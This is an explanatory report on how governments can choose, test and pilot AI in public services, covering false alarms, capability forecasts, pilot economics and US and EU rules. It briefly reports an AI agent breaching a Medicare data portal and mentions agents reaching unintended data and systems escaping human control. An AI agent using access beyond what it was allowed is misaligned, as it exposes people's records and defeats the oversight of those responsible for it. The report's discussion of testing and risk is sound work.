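# How governments can plan AI adoption in public services when future capabilities are uncertain

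## What governments are deciding and why it is hard to plan

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast the weather, choose tax returns for audit, summarise medical records and answer questions from the public. AI here means software that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, which is roughly the definition used by the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* points out that debate tends to treat governments as regulators of AI or investors in it. A public body that uses AI in its own services must also decide which task to try a system on, how to find out whether the system does the task better than staff do, how far to extend it and when to withdraw it.

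Experts disagree about how safe today's AI systems are, and at least as much about what AI will be able to do in two or three years. A government may need about that long to buy and install a large computer system.

### Three kinds of system

A forecasting model learns from past measurements how a quantity tends to change, then predicts its future values. The main example below is AI weather models, which developers train on decades of atmospheric records to compute tomorrow's weather from today's. A forecasting model does one job, and anyone can check its predictions against what happened, often within days.

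A scoring model ranks cases so staff know which to look at first. The US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 AI models and some 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to the Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026). The US tax authority uses similar models to choose which tax returns to audit. Checking a scoring model is harder than checking a forecast because officials learn the truth mainly about the cases they investigate, so a fraudulent claim with a low score may never be found.

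General-purpose language models are the third kind. They learn from very large collections of text, and people can use the same model for letters, summaries or computer programs. Developers can turn such a model into an AI agent by giving it tools and letting it carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists a clinical data summariser and a telephone voice bot among its uses. The models' wide range of uses makes them harder to test, since an agency that sees good results on summaries still knows little about how the same model will handle a benefits enquiry.

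The OECD notes that some people would not consider older software that follows hand-written "if this, then that" rules to be AI, so any count of government AI depends partly on the definition used.

### From research to full use

News reports often describe a government as "using AI" when it has only tried it out. The four stages in the table below differ in what they commit a government to. The manual baseline is the measured performance of the existing process, run by staff with their usual tools. In a silent run, the system works on real cases, and the team records its outputs but does not act on them.

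| Stage | What happens | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A team explores whether a method could work at all, usually on old data | Staff time and access to data; the team can drop the idea without anyone outside noticing |
| Evaluation | The team compares one particular system with the manual baseline, on past cases or in a silent run | The work of measuring the baseline, and a result that somebody must then answer for |
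| Pilot | Staff use the system on live cases, in a limited area and for a fixed period, to inform a decision about wider use | Responsibility for real mistakes, training for staff, a route for complaints, and a decision at the end |
| Full use | The system becomes the normal way of doing the work | Long contracts, changed jobs, and a service that depends on the system unless the agency keeps a fallback |

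The system's errors first affect the public when an agency moves from evaluation to a pilot. Moving from a pilot to full use makes it harder to turn back, because an agency tends to lose the staff, tools and authority to run the service without AI once it stops using them.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

Scoring models and warning systems make two kinds of mistake. They can raise a false alarm, which means flagging a case where nothing is wrong or warning of an event that doesn't happen, or they can miss a case or event they should have caught. How often each mistake occurs depends on the system and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases where the problem or event actually occurs.

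Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims and 100 of them contain a serious error, a base rate of 1 percent. A scoring model flags 90 of the 100 faulty claims. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound claims, which adds 495 false alarms. Staff then have to review 585 flagged claims, of which only 90, about 15 percent, contain a serious error.

Two different percentages therefore describe the model's false alarms. It flags 5 percent of sound claims, and 85 percent of its flags are wrong. A supplier could quote the first figure and a claimants' charity the second, and both would be correct. Two thirds of the model's flags would be right if it were used in an office where 10 percent of claims were faulty. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The model classifies about 95 percent of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 percent, because only 1 percent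 of claims in the example are faulty.

At the volume of the Medicare and Medicaid reviews, a model that flagged just 1 percent of sound claims would send about 40,000 false alarms a day to about 500 people. An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the model flags a claim, but it will then miss more real errors. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it. A false alarm may delay money a family needs for rent, while a missed overpayment costs taxpayers. The balance is different for storm warnings, because people can die if the model misses a storm.

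### How much governments use AI now

The United States publishes a detailed official count of AI uses in federal agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces it to a 2020 executive order from the first Trump administration that told agencies to list their AI uses. The Biden administration continued the effort. The 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office completed in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, followed by NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367. Agencies classed 445 use cases as "high-impact", a label for uses with serious consequences for people's rights or safety, and 215 of those are at Veterans Affairs.

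The rate of growth is unclear because sources give different totals for 2024. GovExec gives 1,757 use cases, which makes the rise 105 percent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133, which makes it about 70 percent, although the magazine calls it more than double.

A use case is also not the same as a system, since the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets an agency report certain common uses once even if many of its offices have them. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out their national security uses. The list also mixes stages of adoption. CDO Magazine reports more than 1,800 deployed systems, or about half of the entries. The total does not show how heavily any service relies on AI, because an office transcription tool and a model that screens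 millions of claims can each count as one entry.

In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70 percent of the countries covered had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33 percent had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy. The index had no data for the United States or Germany. In 2025, the OECD judged that the use of AI was growing but had not yet transformed government.

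### Why plans date quickly

Governments planning to use AI in public services have to assume something about what AI can do, and such assumptions have become outdated within months. The same OECD chapter described AI agents as very early systems with many limitations and risks. A year later, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) stated that AI systems already operated with high autonomy. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on science, published these scenarios for testing policy to replace a set it had released fourteen months earlier.

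The UK document cites, among other evidence, an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates that in March 2024 the leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, the task length at which they succeeded half the time had risen to 12 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which it calls the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, which is usually several times faster than a person.

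METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That pace may not hold, but if it did, the tasks would become about a hundred times longer over a two-year procurement.

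Specialists also struggle to predict this trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best measured model was at about five hours. Her central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, is near the top of her range, though METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

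The measure leaves out much of what matters to a public service. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are cleaner than most real work. Each task is self-contained and a computer can mark the answer. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire, rather than an experienced official who knows the files. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for work such as paying pensions. METR does not publish a figure for 99 percent reliability because measuring it would take many more tasks. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks near its limit, OpenAI's older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

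The speed of the trend is more certain than any particular number of hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the others (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The 12-hour figure came with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and correcting one modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples may not be equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going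 from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The trend has so far carried over only partly to ordinary work. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and in one of them models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that, at 80 percent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees in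 its own work and 41 times longer than what Google sees. His comparison concerns research at AI companies, which is also very different from work in a benefits office, but it suggests that a planner who reads "a working week" as a description of what an agent could do in a government department next month will badly overestimate it.

The trend also tracks only general-purpose models, which are one of the three kinds of system. Flood forecasts, for example, do not become twice as accurate when agents can write longer programs.

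### Acting early and acting late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting predicament the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) restates it for public administration in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. A government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while one that waits for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm and, as advocates of faster adoption stress, miss out on better services.

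David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma of control adds to the evidence dilemma because options shrink while governments wait. An office that has used a scoring model for five years knows a good deal about the model's mistakes, but it may also have let its experienced caseworkers go and rebuilt its procedures around the score.

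The difficulty varies by system. A weather service can compare a new forecasting model with the actual weather for a whole season before anybody relies on it, so it learns much of what it needs to know while the model is still easy to change. An office using a scoring model learns more slowly, because what it learns depends on which cases staff investigate. Suppliers of language models may replace them every few months, a complication that Collingridge's account does not cover, so what an office has learned about one version may not hold for the next.

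## Choosing what to test while experts disagree about safety

An agency usually has more ideas for using AI than staff to test them, and experts disagree about whether public services should adopt AI quickly, slowly or hardly at all. The agency can start choosing what to test before they agree. People who expect opposite results from a tool can both have good reason to want it tested, as long as the test would show who is right and couldn't do much damage.

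### The arguments about speed

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a government that adopts AI slowly now may well rush to adopt it later. The paper concerns the US federal government and was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Vaintrob reasons that pressure to automate grows while an agency holds back, until a conspicuous failure or a change of political priorities forces the agency to act. With little time and few people who understand the technology, it then cuts corners on testing and security. By that point the systems are more capable, and so more dangerous to install without good safeguards. Fewer companies may sell them, which would leave the government with less bargaining power.

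The evidence that the government lags is stronger than the evidence that lagging leads to a rush. Vaintrob notes that private employers' job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. In a White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, described a widening gap and blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement. But Vaintrob gives no example of a government that held back and then rushed, so the claim that one leads to the other rests on reasoning about incentives. Federal agencies have reported many more AI uses since Vaintrob's paper appeared.

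Vaintrob does not want governments to adopt AI quickly everywhere, because hasty adoption could let outsiders influence government decisions through the systems it relies on, or put unreliable software in charge of work that needs reliability. Vaintrob favours a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies tend to drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

Campaigners for restraint worry more about the people who depend on public services. Someone who distrusts a tax authority's software cannot switch to another authority the way they could change banks. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026, objects that outsiders cannot see how governments' AI systems store and process data about citizens and staff. The charity wants close scrutiny now, while governments' relationships with AI companies are still new, and a higher standard of privacy for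 essential services. It compares AI to oil and gas, where public money helped build powerful industries before anyone held them to account. It also reports that UK officials call their partnerships with AI companies collaborations rather than procurement. The wording could matter because procurement usually leaves a public record of what a government bought. The charity mainly demands openness, which an agency could provide while still running a pilot.

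The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI calls for exceptional measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe what they see as the median outcome, though not a certain one. They expect AI to transform society over decades. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Arvind Narayanan & Sayash Kapoor*, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They think drastic restrictions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

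Other researchers expect severe risks from advanced systems. Xavier summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as concentrated power and institutions that gradually come to depend on AI. Vaintrob's list also includes systems that escape human control. On this view, good results from today's systems are only limited reassurance. A more capable successor may act in ways its predecessor could not, and a department that has handed over its work may be unable to take it back.

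Vaintrob also fears severe risks from AI, and argues that they are a reason to adopt it earlier, because a government that can't use AI may be unable to respond to the dangers it creates. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their argument that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive gradually, but concedes that their policy conclusions may be right. A person's general view of AI is therefore a poor guide to what they would advise about a particular tool.

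### What a test can settle

In the earlier fraud-scoring example, one official might predict 495 false alarms and another 1,500. They disagree about one system in one task, and the office can settle the disagreement by running the model on past claims and having experienced staff check the results.

The same officials may disagree about whether AI in general will remain under human control. A successful trial of a model that scores claims for fraud should hardly change either official's view, because the model can only rank claims. The question does matter when deciding how much access to give an AI agent, or whether to sign a ten-year contract that lets the supplier replace the model at will.

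They may also accept every number and still disagree about whether it is reasonable to delay 495 honest claimants in order to find 90 faulty claims. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, raises a related conflict by asking whether a government's legitimacy comes from its procedures or its competence. Someone who puts procedure first may object to a score that nobody can explain, even if it makes fewer mistakes than staff do. A pilot cannot resolve these disagreements, so a minister or legislature has to, preferably before anyone sees the results and can choose the principle that suits them.

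People arguing about AI in government often mix these disagreements together, so it helps to ask each side what result would change its mind. If either side can name one, the agency may be able to test for it.

### A pilot that both camps would choose

Suppose an agency will either gain 10 million a year from a tool or lose 14 million, counting harm to the public as well as money. Sceptics give the tool a 30 percent chance of working and optimists 80 percent. If the agency doesn't adopt it, the agency neither gains nor loses anything.

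Each camp can calculate the expected value of adoption by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A pilot changes this calculation. Suppose for now that the pilot reveals for certain whether the tool works and takes up none of the year. The agency would then adopt the tool only if it works and would avoid the loss entirely.

| Millions, over one year | Sceptics (30% chance of success) | Optimists (80% chance of success) |
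|---|---|---|
| Adopt at once | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 14 = −6.8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = +5.2 |
| Best choice without a pilot | Don't adopt: 0 | Adopt: 5.2 |
| Pilot first, before its cost | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
| Most the pilot is worth | 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 | 8.0 − 5.2 = 2.8 |

The camps' estimates of the value of adoption differ by 12 million, yet both prefer to run the pilot first if its total cost, including any harm it does, is under 2.8 million. The sceptics would otherwise reject the tool, so they value the chance of discovering that it is good. The optimists want to guard against a loss of 14 million, which they think has a 20% chance of happening, so avoiding it is worth 2.8 million to them (0.2 × 14).

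Adoption breaks even when the chance of success is 14/24, or about 58 percent. Someone who estimates the chance at that level would value the pilot most, at about 5.8 million, because the result is most useful to a person who could go either way. Someone already 99 percent sure that the tool works would pay only 0.14 million. An agency can therefore spend more on testing a tool its advisers are unsure about than one that nearly everyone expects to succeed or fail.

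The calculation handles disagreement about probabilities, but people with different values may still disagree about whether failure should count as a loss of 14 million. If one group thinks the harm to wrongly accused claimants is serious enough to raise that loss to 40 million, the break-even chance of success rises to 80 percent, and even the optimists' estimate of success no longer justifies immediate adoption.

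### When the agreement breaks down

Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a pilot passes 90 percent of the tools that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Sceptics then expect to gain 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 million from good tools that pass and to lose 0.7 × 0.2 × 14 = 1.96 million on bad ones, so the pilot is worth at most 0.74 million to them. It is worth at most 1.44 million to optimists. If the pilot passes 30 percent of bad tools, the sceptics' expected loss rises to 2.94 million and exceeds their expected gain. They would refuse to adopt the tool even after it passed, so the pilot would be worth nothing to them. Small pilots are especially likely to miss rare failures. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a pilot of 1,000 cases.

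The cost of a pilot also depends on who is estimating it. If the agency can confine the tool to a tenth of the cases, and the harm shrinks in proportion, sceptics expect a full-year trial to do 0.98 million of harm (0.7 × 1.4) and optimists expect 0.28 million. Some harm does not shrink with the number of cases. An agent that can copy a whole database could do the full 14 million of damage on the first day of a trial. Sceptics would then expect 9.8 million of harm, more than three times what they would pay, and optimists would expect 2.8 million, which uses up their entire budget before any spending on staff or software. Where the harm includes deaths or leaked medical records, many people would also reject weighing it against money at all. The agency should then look for a test in which the harm cannot happen, such as a silent run or a trial on invented records.

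Testing first also delays any benefit from the tool. If the pilot takes three months of the year, optimists expect 6.0 million from testing first and 5.2 million from adopting at once, so they would pay at most 0.8 million for the pilot. If it takes more than about four months, they would rather adopt immediately, even if the pilot were free. Testing is more attractive when the tool will be used for longer. Over five years, with the first year spent on the pilot, optimists expect 32 million from testing first and 26 million from adopting at once, so they would pay up to 6 million for the pilot.

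That comparison assumes that an agency keeps a bad tool for all five years. If the agency would instead withdraw it after one year, optimists value adopting at once at 37.2 million (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 14), which is more than any year-long pilot could be worth to them. Sceptics would still prefer the pilot, which they value at 12 million before its cost, to adopting at once, which they value at 5.2 million. The two camps are therefore more likely to agree about piloting a tool when it would be hard to remove.

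Finally, an agency may not act on what it learns. By the end of a pilot, staff have changed their routines, a supplier has a contract to defend and a minister may have announced a success. Vaintrob warns of a similar effect on a larger scale, in which steady adoption makes officials less alert to the risks and more eager to automate. In the example, if the chance that the agency will keep a failed tool anyway is above about 31 percent, the sceptics are better off with no pilot, even a free one. Optimists worry instead that a pilot will be used to shelve a good idea. If the chance that a successful tool will not be adopted after the pilot is above 35 percent, they do better to press for immediate adoption. Agencies do sometimes stop, as Amsterdam did when it abandoned a welfare-fraud model after a pilot, but an agency that wants both camps' support should write down beforehand what result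 would lead it to stop.

### Four questions for sorting candidate uses

Agencies rarely have good probabilities for the calculation above, but they can ask four simpler questions about each proposed use:

1. How bad is an error?
2. Can the agency undo it?
3. How soon will staff learn what the right answer was?
4. Is there a manual baseline to compare against?

A test could do more harm if errors are severe and hard to undo. The agency could learn more from it if the correct answer becomes known quickly and there is a baseline for comparison. Xavier also recommends classifying uses by whether errors are reversible, along with the type of risk and the sensitivity of the sector, but leaves out the two factors that affect learning, without which an agency might choose a harmless test that teaches it nothing.

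The table applies the questions to four uses. Hurricane guidance means the computer predictions that forecasters study before they issue an official forecast.

| Use | How bad is an error? | Can the agency undo it? | How soon does the truth emerge? | Is there a manual baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane guidance | People may die if a warning is late or covers the wrong place | No, once the storm has struck, though forecasters can ignore bad guidance before then | Within days | Yes, forecasters have scored their own predictions for decades |
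| Benefits-fraud score | A household may lose money it needs, or the agency may pay a false claim | Partly: it can repay the money, but cannot reverse an eviction | After weeks or months, and mainly for claims that staff investigate | Seldom ready, because few offices know how many faulty claims their staff miss |
| Public chatbot | Anything from a minor annoyance to a missed deadline for a benefit | Often, if the agency keeps the conversation and honours what the chatbot promised | Within days if staff check a sample of answers, otherwise perhaps never | Possible: staff can put the same questions to the telephone helpline |
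| AI agent with access to records | It may disclose or corrupt many people's files at once | It can restore altered files from a backup, but cannot recall disclosed ones | At once for some errors, after months or never for a quiet leak | For routine work such as updating an address, yes; for rare security failures, hardly |

Hurricane guidance is the best candidate for an early test, even though its errors could be the deadliest. A weather service can run the new model through a storm season without publishing or acting on its forecasts, so nobody is exposed to its mistakes. A service that ranked possible tests only by the severity of errors might put hurricane guidance last and miss the safest chance to learn how well the model works.

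The chatbot is a reasonable second choice if the agency starts with topics where a wrong answer is easy to correct, such as office hours and required forms. The agency could initially exclude questions about whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit. Staff would have to check a random sample of answers, because complaints come only from people who notice a wrong answer.

For the fraud score, the agency first needs to measure its existing process. Staff need to examine a random sample of all claims, including those that neither the model nor a caseworker flags, to learn what each misses. This takes weeks of skilled work and produces nothing to announce, so agencies may be tempted to skip it. The sample is useful even if they decide against the model, because it shows how much fraud and error there is.

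The agency should test the agent last, starting with invented records on a system with no connection to the real ones. An agent may also reach data that nobody meant it to have. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. After the first tests, the agency could let the agent read a few real files without changing or sending anything, and widen its access only as the results justify it. With narrow permissions, an error that might have affected a million people can affect only fifty, and this limit does more to make a pilot acceptable to sceptics than any argument about probabilities.

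The answers can change as agencies prepare. An office that builds a manual baseline for fraud this year makes later fraud tools easier to test, and an agency that keeps detailed logs and backups can undo more of an agent's mistakes. These preparations may be worth funding before the agency picks a product.

### How US and EU rules sort the same uses

Governments also have to follow the law, which sorts AI uses mainly by how they could affect people. The main US document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued in 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that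 15 categories of use are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services, decisions on benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact uses:

- test the system before using it
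- assess its likely impact
- monitor it afterwards
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- offer human review and appeals, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must show the expected benefit compared with existing agency processes, so an agency that has measured how well its manual process performs already has part of the evidence it needs. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. An agency must now stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

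The duties have survived a change of administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that M-25-21 combined the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. An agency that designs its tests around these duties is therefore less likely to have to start again after an election.

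Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and keep it on a central list. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption suits the chatbot well, but it suits the fraud score less because anyone planning a false claim would opt out. Keeping the agent's pilot short may offer little protection, since the agent could disclose a database within an hour.

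The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels, from banned to minimal risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). Annex III of the Act lists most of the public-service uses that count as "high-risk". Its entries on essential services include systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits and systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency crews, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Providers and users of high-risk systems will have duties including risk management, data quality control and human oversight.

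Most of those duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the dates as of December 2026 are:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
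| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as benefits | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement did not affect the duty to disclose. The delay happened partly because suppliers lacked technical standards for how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by then. Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems, by August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*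 (2026).

These dates give public bodies an awkward incentive to install systems early. An agency that installs a fraud score in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties, if it doesn't significantly change the system's design. An agency that installs the same score a month later must comply from the start. Data protection and equality laws apply in either case. Agencies would do better to test against the high-risk duties now, because they will have to meet them during the contract.

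The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which uses are high-risk, and the public could comment on them until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a human case handler investigates each flag. The high-risk rules require human involvement, but it never changes a system's classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The draft would exempt some preparatory tools, but not those that profile individuals.

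Applied to the four examples, the two sets of rules give these results:

| Use | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act, read with the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane guidance | High-impact if it is a principal basis for safety decisions; less clearly so if it is one of many inputs to a forecaster | Possibly exempt when it helps to position crews before a storm and a human commander decides where to send them |
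| Benefits-fraud score | Presumed high-impact | High-risk |
| Public chatbot | Usually not, unless it controls whether people can apply for a critical service | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk if it evaluates a person's eligibility |
| AI agent with access to records | Depends on which decisions or actions its output leads to | Depends on its intended purpose |

Both sets of rules treat the fraud score strictly, which fits how poorly it does on the four questions, but they are less helpful about the agent. An agent that retrieves files or corrects addresses may not decide anything about anyone's benefits, so it could fall outside both high categories even though it has access to every record in the department. OMB's description of the risks from AI use also leaves out the security of the data that agencies feed into a model, which their ordinary information security rules cover. The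 EU's 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. For now, an agency has to judge how dangerous an agent is by its permissions as well as its purpose.

Neither set of rules specifies what an agency should test first. A high-impact label adds duties but is not a reason to avoid a use, since the label covers many of the services where a better process would help people most. OMB requires impact assessments to cover the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it.

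### Uses that never reach the list

An agency can only sort the ideas that somebody has proposed. The Beeck Center, a public-interest research centre at Georgetown University, argues that US agencies have focused on finding fraud and rule-breaking and paid too little attention to helping people get the benefits they are entitled to. Eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the forms, checks and renewals are too hard to complete. The centre would consider a system a failure if it caught more fraud but wrongly cut off eligible people.

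The criticism is plausible, though the centre has not measured the imbalance. It says a "significant share" of government AI looks for problems such as fraud, and supports this with large examples from Medicare and the tax authority. It also reports that about half of recent federal uses belong to a category that covers internal work such as finance, personnel and buildings, and many of those have nothing to do with fraud. These figures do not show how many systems help people obtain benefits.

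Fraud tools might come first because they produce a figure that an agency can announce. The US Justice Department, for example, said AI-assisted enforcement had helped to stop more than $14.6 billion in alleged health-care fraud. By contrast, no agency's accounts show a loss when a family never applies for food assistance.

The Beeck Center's counterexample is Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and others need to work. The department issued 35 percent more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and workers earned an estimated $54 million in extra wages by starting sooner. These figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the department or a rise in applications.

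Tools that improve access can also do well on the four questions. One example is a tool that checks a benefit application for missing documents before the applicant submits it. If the tool wrongly asks for a payslip, the applicant loses some time and a caseworker can waive the request. The office learns within weeks whether the application was complete, and it probably already knows how many applications it returns as incomplete. With a fraud score, the office would need months of case reviews before it could begin to judge the tool.

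## Comparing AI with the manual process on accuracy and safety

Few agencies have a baseline for the accuracy of their manual process, because they usually know how many cases they close and how long people wait, but rarely how many decisions are wrong. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists difficulty in demonstrating results among the problems common to every government function it reviewed.

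### Measuring the manual baseline

An agency can build a baseline from closed cases. It draws a random sample, hides the original decision and gives each file to several experienced officers, who decide it without seeing one another's answers. Their majority view becomes the reference answer. The agency then records how often the original decisions were wrong, how often the officers disagreed, how long each case took and how much staff time it used.

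In Los Angeles, when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff may be the only people who check the claim. They receive up to 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students reviewed each case for about 14 minutes, using guidelines that judges and court attorneys had helped to write. The reviewers found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of cases and reduced the amount in 10 percent, and that 32 percent contained errors the creditor should have corrected first. The researchers used these reviews as the right answers instead of the court's past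 decisions, because a model trained or marked on hurried decisions would learn to repeat their mistakes.

The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can overstate how consistent they are. On one requirement, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, the students agreed 92 percent of the time. But most cases met the requirement, so they would have agreed about 84 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. When reviewers agree only moderately, a small difference between staff and a model may come from mistakes in the reference answers.

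Disagreement also sets a minimum for the error rate. If two officers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 percent of cases, their average error rate is therefore at least 10 percent. The true rate may be higher, since they can also both be wrong on the same case.

*Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' complex decision-making* describes a way to assess decisions that have several acceptable answers. Researchers wrote short case descriptions with model answers, then asked senior social workers in London how far an answer could depart from the model answer and still be acceptable.

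An agency also has to decide whether accuracy means following the rules strictly. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and it applied precedent more accurately than they did. It was almost exactly as strict as a group of students whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges. If an agency wants staff to make exceptions for hardship, it should say so before the test, or the model's refusals to make them will be counted as accurate. *Judge AI* also warns that a language model may have read the outcomes of published cases during training, so an agency should test it on files that were never public.

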